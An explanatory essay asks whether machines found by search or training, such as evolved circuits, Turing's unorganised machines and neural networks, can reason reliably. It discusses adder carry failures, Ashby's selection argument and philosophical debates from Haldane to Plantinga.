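# Can Machines Found by Search, Not Designed for Logic, Reason Reliably?

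## What the question asks

Engineers build most logical machines from a plan. The designer of a pocket calculator knows what each part of the chip is for and can explain why it gives the right sum. Other machines are found by a process that tries many arrangements and keeps those that give right answers, without anyone planning the insides. Natural selection shaped brains this way. Engineers have evolved electronic circuits in a similar way, and they produce artificial neural networks, including the language models behind today's chat assistants, by a related process called training. The question is whether machines found in such ways can reason reliably, which means reaching conclusions that follow from the premises, at a known low error rate, over a stated range of cases that includes cases nobody has tried.

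### A circuit with four cases

Exclusive-or is a rule that takes two true/false inputs and outputs true when exactly one of them is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule fits in a table of four rows. A NAND gate, a basic electronic component, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Four NAND gates are enough to compute exclusive-or. Gate 1 takes the inputs A and B. Gate 2 takes A and the output of gate 1, gate 3 takes B and the output of gate 1, and gate 4 takes the outputs of gates 2 and 3.

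| A | B | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 (the answer) | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an engineer designed this circuit, and a computer found a different one by wiring gates together at random. Arthur and Polak (2004) ran such a search in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. Their program started with only NAND gates, combined components at random, and kept any circuit that matched a target truth table better than its predecessors. It found circuits for exclusive-or and many other functions. Some were built in ways an engineer would not choose, and some contained modules that did nothing.

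If the engineer's circuit and the computer's circuit both pass all four rows of the truth table, they give the same output for every possible input. As long as the gates work, the two circuits are equally reliable, regardless of how each was made.

### An adder with 2^128 cases

A circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the same calculation for a smaller machine at his university, a multiplier for 27-bit integers. At tens of microseconds per multiplication, its 2^54 cases would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion a second they would now take about seven months, so faster hardware has made some exhaustive tests feasible, though not the adder's. Dijkstra concluded that trust in such a mechanism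 has to rest on its internal structure, since testing it as a black box can cover only a sample of cases.

An adder of the usual design is easy to prove correct because of its structure. The circuit works as people add on paper. Each place has a small unit, called a full adder, which takes one digit from each number and the carry from the place before, and gives a digit of the sum and a new carry. Its three inputs make a table of eight rows, which anyone can check. If every unit is right whenever its incoming carry is right, and the first carry is 0, then all 64 places are right. Software can do the equivalent without human insight by passing formulas through the gates instead of particular numbers, so that one pass covers every input. *PolyAdd* proves that for three standard adder designs, the work this takes grows only polynomially with the length of the numbers. Those proofs don't cover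 adders with other internal layouts.

An adder found by search comes with no ready-made argument that it is correct. Its finder has only the circuit and a list of sums it got right. Random sums are a poor test because they rarely involve long carries. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) points out that when two random binary numbers are added, the chance that a carry travels k places is 2^-k. A 64-bit adder that failed to carry beyond 40 places would almost certainly pass a million random tests.

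Price and his co-authors found this fault in Neural GPUs, a type of network that applies the same local operation repeatedly. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the networks got more than 99% of much longer random sums entirely right, but they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. By 2025 the weakness was smaller but still present. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested networks on at least 500 sums for each length of carry. The networks had trained on sums of up to 10 digits and then on their own answers to sums of up to 19. With the digits written in reverse order, accuracy stayed near-perfect at every carry length. In the ordinary order, it fell to 80% when the carry ran through 20 places.

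So the adder's origin matters only indirectly, because a plan supplies an argument about the untried cases. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a learning program that favours networks with short descriptions. From the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, it produced a network small enough for the researchers to see where it kept the carry, and they proved that it adds every pair of integers correctly. The best conventional networks in the same comparison never passed 79.4% on the test sets. Nobody designed the small network, but it is as trustworthy as a designed one. Other found machines may permit such an argument too, but someone has to discover it afterwards, and for a large machine that may be very hard.

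### Circuits, networks and weights

A Boolean function is a rule that turns a fixed number of true/false inputs into one true/false output, and its truth table lists the output for each combination of inputs. Exclusive-or is one of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) starts from the general count, which is 2^(2^B) functions of B inputs. For six inputs, that is about 1.8 × 10^19. The 64-bit adder amounts to 65 Boolean functions of the same 128 inputs, one for each digit of the sum.

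*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) defines a circuit as a finite, loop-free network of elementary logical operations (gates). Because there are no loops, the gates can be evaluated in an order where each gate's inputs are ready before they are needed. NAND gates alone are enough to build a circuit for any Boolean function.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The weights determine what the network computes. Suppose a unit has two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a constant of 3, and outputs 1 when the total is above zero. The totals for the four input pairs are 3, 1, 1 and −1, so the unit is a NAND gate. Networks can therefore do whatever circuits can. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* proves that a network exists for every Boolean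 function, although in the worst case its size roughly doubles with each added input. Most of the disagreement is about whether a given search will ever find the right network, which the proof does not settle.

### Four ways a machine can arise

People often call all unplanned machines "random". The word covers processes that have little in common.

| Process | What is random | What selects | Feedback at each step | What people still fix in advance |
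|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assembly | The whole arrangement | Nothing | None | The kind and number of parts, and how to draw them |
| Random search | Every candidate, drawn afresh | A test that candidates pass or fail | None: a new draw makes no use of earlier failures | The parts, the test and the number of tries |
| Evolutionary search | The changes made to the best candidates so far | A score for each candidate | Which candidates did better | The parts, the score and the rules of variation |
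| Gradient training | The starting weights and, usually, the order of the examples | A score for the error on examples | For every weight, which way to move it to reduce the error | The network's layout, the examples, the score and the step size |

The measure in the third column is called fitness in evolution and reward or loss in machine learning. Here, "selection score" refers to any of these.

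Chance has less influence on the methods further down the table, but it can matter even in gradient training. Price and colleagues trained one decimal adder 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. They then measured how long a carry had to be before a network got half its sums wrong. For 94% of the networks, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the rest managed at least 33, and the best reached 112. All the networks had the same layout and training task, so a statement about "the trained adder" would have been false for some of them.

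Arthur and Polak's program belongs with evolutionary search because it drew its components from a growing library of earlier successes. It built an adder for two 8-bit numbers, which random draws had a negligible chance of finding because there are more than 10^177,554 possible truth tables of that size. But the researchers had listed the intermediate goals. With a short list of useful ones, the program reached the 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When they removed the full adder from the list, it did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Although nobody designed the circuit, the goals supplied a good part of the knowledge of how to build an adder.

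Real systems can mix these processes. In 1948 Alan Turing described randomly wired networks of NAND gates and proposed organising them by training, and he also suggested using an evolutionary search. A brain's general layout comes from evolution, and much of its detail comes from learning within one life. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) treats natural selection as learning by trial and error, and uses trained networks to generate hypotheses about how living circuits work.

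### Parts, behaviour and procedure

The word "logical" can describe a machine's components, its answers or its method, and an argument that switches between these meanings goes wrong. A machine's components are logical if each one computes a Boolean function, as a NAND gate does. Its answers are logical if they agree with a rule of logic or arithmetic over some range of inputs. Its method is logical if its inner steps justify the answer, as when an adder works out each carry and passes it to the next place.

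A machine made of logical parts can still give wrong answers. TECH-712, one of Arthur and Polak's intermediate circuits, was built from NAND gates like all the others. As a 2-bit adder, it got the two higher digits of the sum right and the lowest digit wrong.

Correct answers also don't show which procedure produced them. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of networks trained to predict the output of short computer programs, lists ways to get sums mostly right without being able to add. A network could add digit by digit and ignore carries, which works whenever there are none. Or it could memorise the sums of all two-digit numbers and cut longer sums into pieces of that size. These are shortcuts, meaning procedures that give right answers on the tested cases but fail on others that the intended rule covers. The paper acknowledges that it is not known how far its own network relied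 on memorisation.

The opposite combination, a recognisable procedure running on parts that are not logic gates, also occurs. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained grids of cells to add. Every cell repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours' values by the same learned rule, and the values are graded numbers, so no single part is a logic gate. Each bit is represented by a disc of cells whose average is either positive or negative. In the trained adders they found a wave that travels from the lowest digit to the highest at about 3.5 updates per place, much as a carry does in an ordinary adder, although the selection score had covered only the output digits. To test whether the wave mattered, they held one of the 16 numbers in each cell at zero. In one 8-bit adder, 90% of the sums without a carry stayed right, compared with 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more places. Only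 10 of the test sums had no carry, so the 90% is rough, but two other adders showed the same pattern.

### Capability and reliability

A machine is capable of solving a kind of problem if it sometimes gives the right answer. It is reliable if its error rate is low, someone has grounds for knowing that rate, and the range of cases the rate applies to is stated.

Zhechev and Walas's adders all reached 100% on random test sums, but some still made errors. When the researchers tried every possible pair of numbers on two 8-bit adders, they found 7 wrong answers from one and 6 from the other, out of 65,536 pairs. A random sample of a thousand pairs would miss all seven errors about nine times in ten. Of thirteen 4-bit adders, eleven were perfect and two failed on a single pair each. Reliability also depended on how long the adders ran, which a user might not think to ask about. They had trained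 on runs of up to 128 updates, and when the researchers let four of them run longer, three had lost most of their right answers by update 256.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from success rate in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. For one measure, consistency, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0, while an agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other scores 1, though both succeed 50% of the time. A user who knows which tasks the second agent can solve may rely on it for those, but can't rely on the first agent for any task. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains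 in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, measured by a broader index that also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success.

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability roughly p^N. If each stage of a 64-stage adder independently erred one time in a hundred, the adder would get about 53% of its sums right. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of 64 inferences if every inference must be correct and nothing catches mistakes along the way.

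### Three views

Addition is a simple form of reasoning, and it is a useful example because its answers follow from fixed rules and nobody disputes them. The wider disagreement is about machines whose tasks are harder to specify and whose internal workings are harder to understand. Three views of these machines recur.

One view is that selecting for right answers can produce a machine that reasons, because over enough varied cases a sound procedure becomes the best way to score well, and the search will tend to find it. A second view is that the search keeps whatever produces right answers on the cases it scores, including shortcuts, whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound. A third view is that reliability comes from checking and redundancy around the machine, such as comparing several independent answers or passing each proof through a program that accepts only valid steps, so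 the machine itself does not need to be reliable.

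## The view that selection for right answers can build a reasoner

Turing gave the oldest full statement of this view in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory in London. He proposed to start with a machine that had no plan and teach it to do a definite job. According to Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, the head of the laboratory, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay", and it went unpublished until 1968.

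### Turing's unorganised machines

Turing called a machine unorganised if its builder had put it together largely at random from standard parts. The simplest kind, the A-type, consists of many identical NAND units. For each unit, the builder picks two units at random and connects their outputs to its inputs. At every tick of a central clock, each unit computes its new state from the states those two units had on the previous tick.

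An A-type can contain loops, so it can keep changing without any input. Suppose there are five units, where unit 1 reads units 2 and 3, unit 2 reads 3 and 5, unit 3 reads 4 and 5, unit 4 reads 3 and itself, and unit 5 reads 2 and itself. Starting from the states 11001, the machine goes to 11110, 01101, 00110, 11101 and back to 00110. It then alternates between the last two patterns, which is orderly but useless behaviour. Teuscher and Sanchez give this sequence as an example.

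To make such a machine teachable, Turing put a switch into every connection and called the result a B-type. Each switch consists of three more NAND units. Two of them invert each other's output, so together they can store one bit as a constant 0 or 1. The third combines that bit with the signal on the connection. If the bit is 1, the signal comes out inverted. If it is 0, the output is always 1, which in effect cuts the connection. A teacher who can set these bits can organise the machine without rewiring it. Turing claimed that, with enough units and suitable settings, a B-type could do any required job and could even become a universal machine, one that can run any program that fits in its storage. He left out the proof because it was too far from his main argument.

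The claim is false for B-types as Turing defined them. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, pointed out that B-types cannot compute some Boolean functions and suggested that doubters try to build exclusive-or. Teuscher and Sanchez explain why. When both switches leading into a unit are on, the unit receives the inverses of its two signals, and the NAND of those inverses is the OR of the original signals. With only one switch on, the unit passes on that switch's signal, and with both off it outputs 0. None of these outputs can fall from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1, and joining such units together doesn't change that. Exclusive-or has only four cases, but no training could have taught it to a B-type, because its output must fall from 1 to 0 when the inputs change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 1.

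The fault is easy to repair. Copeland and Proudfoot put two switches in series on every connection, so that the second undoes the first one's inversion. Teuscher and Sanchez get the same effect with one extra inverting unit. Webster, in *The WB-type network, unstable states and evolution*, prefers to leave some connections without a switch. Any of these changes lets the network compute every Boolean function, so Turing's general idea still holds. But training can only find machines that some setting of the adjustable parts produces, and even Turing misjudged what his parts could produce.

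He also had no procedure for choosing the settings. He hoped to program "teaching policies" into a computer that simulated the network, let it run, and then look in like an inspector of schools. Half a century later, Teuscher and Sanchez tried something similar with a repaired network of 100 units. They scored each candidate network by how many of 20 patterns of 16 × 16 dots it sorted correctly into two classes. They evolved the wiring for 200 generations of 50 candidates each, then fixed it and searched over the switches alone. The method succeeded on this task, but they found that it could solve only the simpler classification tasks in a reasonable time. Since all 20 patterns counted towards the score, the result doesn't show whether the network could classify new ones.

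Turing himself experimented with a different design, the P-type, which is a table of instructions with gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it enters a 0 or a 1 at random and marks the entry as tentative. A pleasure signal from the teacher makes all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them. *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013) classes this as reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Turing turned one P-type with added memory into a universal machine, but he found the result "perhaps a little disappointing" because the method required so much intelligence from the teacher. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute the later success of network training to weights that change in small steps, whereas Turing's switches could only be on or off.

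### Fallible machines and ignorant teachers

Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He added that learned processes do not make the result completely certain.

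In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing argued against demanding certainty from machines, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was replying to an objection based on theorems in logic, including his own, which show that no mechanical procedure can correctly settle every mathematical question of certain kinds. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. Turing said that human mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and he asked for the same allowance for machines.

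The theorems concern unlimited classes of questions, so they don't prevent a machine from being right every time over a limited range, as a correct 64-bit adder is. Turing's remark is a good answer to the claim that a fallible machine cannot think, but it doesn't excuse mistakes in routine inferences or indicate how many mistakes to expect.

### Ashby's argument from selection

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied self-regulating machines, explained how a machine could do more than its designer knew how to do. His 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* challenges the old claim that a machine can contain no more design than its maker put into it. Ashby answered that a designer can build a machine to use information from its own experience, so that the finished design comes partly from the designer and partly from the environment. By keeping the habits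 that win games, a chess machine takes in facts about chess that its builder may never have known.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began by observing that candidate answers are very easy to generate. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, the equation can be encoded in about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, produce that sequence of digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child doodling could also write the equation, but would as readily write that the sum equals 2. A child who has learned mathematics produces fewer equations and is more selective about them.

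He then argued that a small act of selection can set off a larger one. Suppose someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green. Choosing between the two is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50,000. In the same way, a designer can specify what counts as a solution and leave a machine to select one from a far larger range of possibilities than the designer has considered.

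Ashby proposed a machine with a source of random changes and a selector. The selector lets the changes reach the system that needs solving while a stated condition is unmet, and blocks them when it is met, so the system stays as it is. He had already built such a device, the Homeostat, from four interacting boxes of electrical components. Whenever its four needles would not stay stable at their central positions, it switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of settings taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would restore stability.

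Such a search could take far too long. Ashby imagined a chess position with ten men a side and six squares open to each man. Finding the best next two moves by trying everything, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. He replied that this figure is only an upper bound. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred options for each, there are 100^1000 combinations, but a searcher who can judge each part separately needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. The search is also shorter when small changes to a candidate change its performance only slightly, because the searcher can then follow the improvements.

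Ashby hoped that social and economic problems had these helpful properties, but he claimed only that they might. He conceded that chess largely lacks the second, since moving a rook one square can greatly change the value of a position. Logic often lacks it too, because adding a single "not" can reverse a conclusion. Arthur and Polak's circuit search stalled when they removed the full adder from its goals, which illustrates how much can depend on credit for partial success.

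### Recognising a right answer

Ashby proved that if his machine comes to rest, the stated condition holds. The proof is short because the selector is defined to let the machine rest only when the condition holds. The argument therefore depends on a selector that responds differently to right and wrong answers. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby stated generally that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. Random variation supplies none of that information, so the information has to come through the selector.

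Selecting for right answers requires a way to check them, and for many problems checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 1,073,602,561 is 8,191 × 131,071, but finding those factors by hand would take a long search. A machine that produces guesses and a checker that can only multiply can together factorise numbers, even if neither contains a method for factorising.

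But a selector that can recognise right answers cannot necessarily recognise a machine that will give them. Ashby noted that picking one item out of N takes at least log₂ N yes/no signals. There are 2^(2^128) Boolean functions of 128 inputs, so picking out the one that gives a particular digit of a 64-bit sum takes at least 2^128 signals, as many as there are rows in its truth table. No training process can supply more than a tiny fraction of them, so something other than the selector must determine what the machine does in the untried cases.

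People who hold this view reply that a table of 2^128 sums would not fit in any machine, while a procedure for carrying fits in a very small one. If the machine is limited in size and the scored cases are numerous and varied, following the rule may be the easiest way left to score well. The small adder selected for its short description and the carry wave in Zhechev and Walas's networks both support this. But the scored cases have to expose wrong procedures, which random sums failed to do for the Neural GPU.

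### Minsky on parts and conduct

In 1951 Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Dean Edmonds built SNARC, a machine much like the ones Turing had imagined. It was a network of about 40 artificial neurons, made from vacuum tubes and wired largely at random, that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. After a success, the operator gave a reward that made the connections that had just been active more likely to pass a signal in future. Minsky told Jeremy Bernstein of *The New Yorker* in 1981 that they probably never got rid of all the wiring faults, and that it hardly mattered because the random design tolerated them. This was a recollection thirty years later, not a measurement, and learning a maze is far from drawing a valid inference. Still, SNARC showed that reward could improve the behaviour of a physical machine whose builders had not planned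 its connections.

In section 18.1 of *The Society of Mind*, *Must Machines Be Logical?*, Minsky rejects the idea that a machine built on logical principles must behave logically. He gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued that a famous chess-playing automaton had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would never make mistakes. The automaton did have a man hidden inside, but Poe's reason was a bad one. A machine can follow its rules exactly and still play badly, because precise rules can describe bad chess as easily as good chess.

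The orderly logic of computer chips doesn't prove that a program running on them can reason. Disorder inside a trained network doesn't prove that it can't reason either, since Zhechev and Walas's adders work without logic gates.

Minsky also doubted that people often use logic to get new ideas. He thought they find ideas in other ways, then use logic to test them and tidy up the argument. This resembles Ashby's random source and selector, except that the selection happens while someone is thinking. In Turing's proposal, it happens earlier, during the machine's education. A reasoner produced by selection in training may or may not have its own way to test ideas when given a new problem.

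### The argument from brains

Natural selection shaped human brains without a plan, and some of those brains prove theorems. This is the best evidence that an undesigned process can produce a reasoner. Turing described an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as an unorganised machine that training can organise. In *Unorganized machines and the brain*, Webster supports this by pointing out that human DNA cannot hold enough information to specify the position and connections of every neuron. Much of an adult's wiring must therefore come from growth and experience.

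Human evolution disproves the claim that a machine nobody designed can never reason. It is also a stronger example than the view requires, because natural selection favored survival and reproduction rather than correct proofs, and the ability to do mathematics came as a by-product.

The example is much weaker evidence of how often such processes succeed. Evolution has produced an enormous number of nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and as far as anyone knows only one living species writes proofs. People also cannot treat their own case as a random draw, since only a species that reasons can ask how it came to reason. Turing hoped that an experimenter would work faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an experimenter can choose which changes to try. His argument is a reason for optimism about search by engineers, but the evolution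 of brains is not evidence for it.

The example of brains also doesn't establish how often a reasoner built by selection will make errors. People make systematic mistakes in simple logic, and the mathematicians in the example have help that evolution did not provide. They train for years with teachers who already know how to reason, they write down their steps, and they submit their proofs to colleagues who look for errors. It is hard to tell how much of the reliability of published mathematics comes from the brain and how much comes from these practices.

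### Training on checkable answers

AI companies now apply Ashby's scheme on a very large scale. To train a language model to solve problems, they have it write many attempts at each one. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then marks them. It may compare the final answer with a known one, run the model's code on tests, or pass a formal proof through a proof assistant, a program that accepts only valid steps. Training adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The people running it don't need to know how to solve the problems, and they can know as little about the model's inner workings as Turing predicted.

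Unlike the Homeostat, which only had to find a setting that worked and stay there, this training is meant to change the machine that produces the attempts, so that it also does better on problems outside the training set. If a sound method helps with thousands of varied problems while each trick helps with only a few, training should strengthen the method. This is the modern argument for the view. Since 2024, models trained this way have improved greatly at mathematics and coding, to the point of solving open research problems.

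Researchers disagree about what the training has built. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts that checkable answers explain much of the progress in mathematics and code, but he thinks the models have mostly absorbed what the steps of a solution look like and can piece together plausible ones without learning the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in the same essay that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some of the best-known evidence against such models came from a training quirk in older ones. Rising scores on checkable problems can't show who is right, because a program that compares final answers gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to an imitation that happens to reach the right answer.

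## The view that selection rewards success and not sound reasoning

Critics of training by results object that the selection score usually depends only on the machine's outputs in the cases tried. Many different procedures give the same outputs in those cases, so they get the same score. A sound procedure then has no advantage over an unsound one, unless it also takes less computation or is easier for the search to find. Otherwise, the search would find it only by luck.

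### Eight rows out of sixteen

A rule with four true/false inputs has a truth table of 16 rows, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such rules. Suppose an engineer wants parity, which is true when an odd number of the inputs A, B, C and D are true, but tests only the eight rows in which D is 0. A candidate that is right on those eight rows passes whatever it outputs on the other eight, so 2^8 = 256 rules pass, and only one of them is parity.

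The table gives the right answers and those of two other rules that pass. One ignores D and computes the parity of A, B and C. The other stores the right answers for the tested inputs and outputs 0 for all other inputs.

| A, B, C | Right answer, D = 0 (tested) | Right answer, D = 1 (untested) | Rule that ignores D, D = 1 | Memorised table, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
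| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule that ignores D is wrong in every untested row, and the memorised table is wrong in half of them. On any given untested row, 128 of the 256 rules output 1 and the other 128 output 0. If the 256 were equally likely, passing the tests would give no information about the untested rows. Ashby's count of signals implies that only a test of all 16 rows would leave a single rule.

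In practice the 256 are not equally likely, because randomly configured circuits tend to compute functions with short descriptions. That tendency often helps, but here it could favour the wrong rule. Parity built from four-gate exclusive-ors needs two of them (eight NAND gates) for three inputs and three (twelve gates) for four, so a search that prefers small circuits could easily settle on the rule that ignores D. Testing two rows that differ only in D would prevent this, because their right answers differ and a rule that ignores D gives both the same answer.

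Natural selection leaves the same kind of gap. If nearly all the small dark moving objects in a pond are flies, a frog that snaps at any such object eats as well as one that recognises flies. *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010) takes this to be the sort of example that two critics of Darwin's theory had in mind, and dismisses it as an objection to natural selection. The example is no objection, since the frog is well fed either way. But an observer can't infer from the frog's success in the pond what it will do when someone throws it a pellet.

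### Causes and grounds

Philosophers worried about unplanned reasoners long before anyone trained a neural network, though at first they worried about physical causes in general. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) argued in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs true, including his belief that his brain was made of atoms. Karl Popper, in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, quotes a 1932 version in which Haldane wrote that his opinions would be "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". Popper traces the argument back at least to Epicurus.

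In 1940 Haldane recalled that this doubt had pushed him, rather reluctantly, towards idealism, and explained why he had since become a materialist. In 1954 he withdrew the argument itself in an article called *I Repent an Error*. His counterexample was the computer, which obeys the laws of both physics and logic.

Computers disprove the claim that physical causes rule out logical results. But a machine can obey the laws of physics and still be wrong, so Minsky's point about bad chess also applies. Haldane's retraction does not explain what could produce a sound arrangement of parts without a designer.

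By then C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, had taken up Haldane's earlier argument in *Miracles* (1947). Lewis was attacking naturalism, the view that nothing exists outside nature. *A summary of Lewis-Anscombe (at least in part)* (2021) describes his example of two people who believe a neighbour's black dog is dangerous. One has seen the dog muzzled and noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other believes it because a black dog bit him in childhood. The second belief might happen to be true, but its cause had nothing to do with this dog. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, all beliefs are like the second one, because the motions of atoms produce them.

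The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis in a paper to the Socratic Club in Oxford on 2 February 1948. According to *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she objected that Lewis had called natural causes irrational when they are only non-rational. A belief caused by a childhood fright is suspect because frights are known to produce unreasonable beliefs, but a physical cause alone is no reason to distrust a belief. She also asked what Lewis could mean by "valid" beyond the ordinary difference between good and bad arguments. People can explain that difference by examining arguments, and they can still do so after learning that brains are physical.

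Her main point was that the cause of a belief, which explains how someone came to hold it, is different from its ground, which justifies it. Even a complete account of the cause doesn't settle whether the belief is justified. If a man offers evidence that the dog is dangerous, pointing out that a dog once bit him doesn't refute the evidence.

Lewis accepted much of this and rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) explains that he now distinguished two senses of the word "because". "He cried out because it hurt" gives a cause, while "it must have hurt, because he cried out" gives a ground. But he thought it was still unclear how the ground makes any difference to whether someone holds a belief, if physical causes are enough to produce it. Anscombe wrote in 1981 that the new chapter was a real improvement, but that the question of how grounds connect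 with the actual occurrence of a belief was still unanswered.

An adder outputs 5 for 2 + 3 because of the voltages in its gates, and 5 is correct because of the rules of arithmetic. The output matches the correct answer because an engineer arranged the gates so that their voltages follow those rules, and it would also match for other numbers. In a machine that nobody designed, the selection process has to produce this match.

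### Plantinga's evolutionary argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that natural selection gives no assurance of such agreement. He published the argument in 1993 and has restated it several times. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, uses R for the claim that human cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. N is naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. E is the claim that these faculties arose by the mechanisms of current evolutionary theory. The argument concerns P(R | N & E), the probability that the faculties are reliable if N and E are both true, and it runs as follows:

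1. P(R | N & E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to stop believing R.
3. Anyone with a reason to stop believing R has a reason to doubt every belief those faculties produce.
4. N and E are among those beliefs, so accepting them together is self-defeating.

Plantinga argues against the combination of evolution with naturalism. He does not object to evolution itself, because he thinks God could have guided it.

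He supports the first step by imagining creatures much like people and considering four ways their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. The beliefs might have no effect on behaviour, or they might affect it only as physical structures in the brain, with their content (what they are about) making no difference. In both cases survival would not depend on whether the beliefs were true. The third possibility is that the content affects behaviour and does harm, which he sets aside as very unlikely. The fourth is the common-sense view that the content affects behaviour and helps the creature survive.

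Plantinga argues that even on the common-sense view, false beliefs can lead to actions that aid survival. He describes a prehistoric man named Paul who runs from a tiger. Paul may want to be eaten, but run off to find a better prospect whenever he sees a tiger because he thinks that one is unlikely to eat him. Or he may think the tiger is a friendly cat and believe that running away from it is the way to pet it. These stories cover only one action, so Plantinga also describes how most of Paul's beliefs could be false at once. If Paul thinks every plant and animal is a witch, his belief that this witch is chasing him is false, but it still makes him run.

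Plantinga then offers some rough figures, though he calls the idea of an actual calculation "laughable". Given N and E, he puts the probability that the content of beliefs affects behaviour (C) at 0.3, and the probability of R at 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false. The overall probability of R is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. This result depends mostly on his low figure for C. With 0.7 for C, it would be 0.69.

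Plantinga gives C a low probability because naturalists usually hold that a belief is a structure of nerve cells. The structure's electrical and chemical properties move the muscles, and it is hard to see what the content adds. One objection is that having a certain content may just be a matter of having certain physical properties. Plantinga replies that those properties would cause the same movements whether the content was true or false, so each belief should get a probability of about 0.5 of being true. Among 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters are true would then be below 10^-58. The arithmetic is correct, but independence is a strange assumption, since beliefs from one pair of eyes are likely to be mostly right or mostly wrong together.

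The step from a low or unknown probability to doubt rests on analogies. Suppose someone buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes at least some unreliable instruments. The buyer can't say how likely this one is to work, and without other information would not trust its reading. Plantinga thinks people who accept N and E should treat their own minds the same way. A check-up at an imaginary "cognitive-reliability laboratory" would not settle the matter, because they would need the faculties they doubt to read the report.

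### Replies to Plantinga

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, attack each of the argument's first three steps. Against the claim that P(R | N & E) is low, they point out that selection acts only on variants that exist. Zebras have no machine guns to use against lions because no such variant ever appeared, not because machine guns would be less useful than running. Plantinga lists false beliefs that would have served Paul well, but he does not show that any ancestral population contained creatures who held them.

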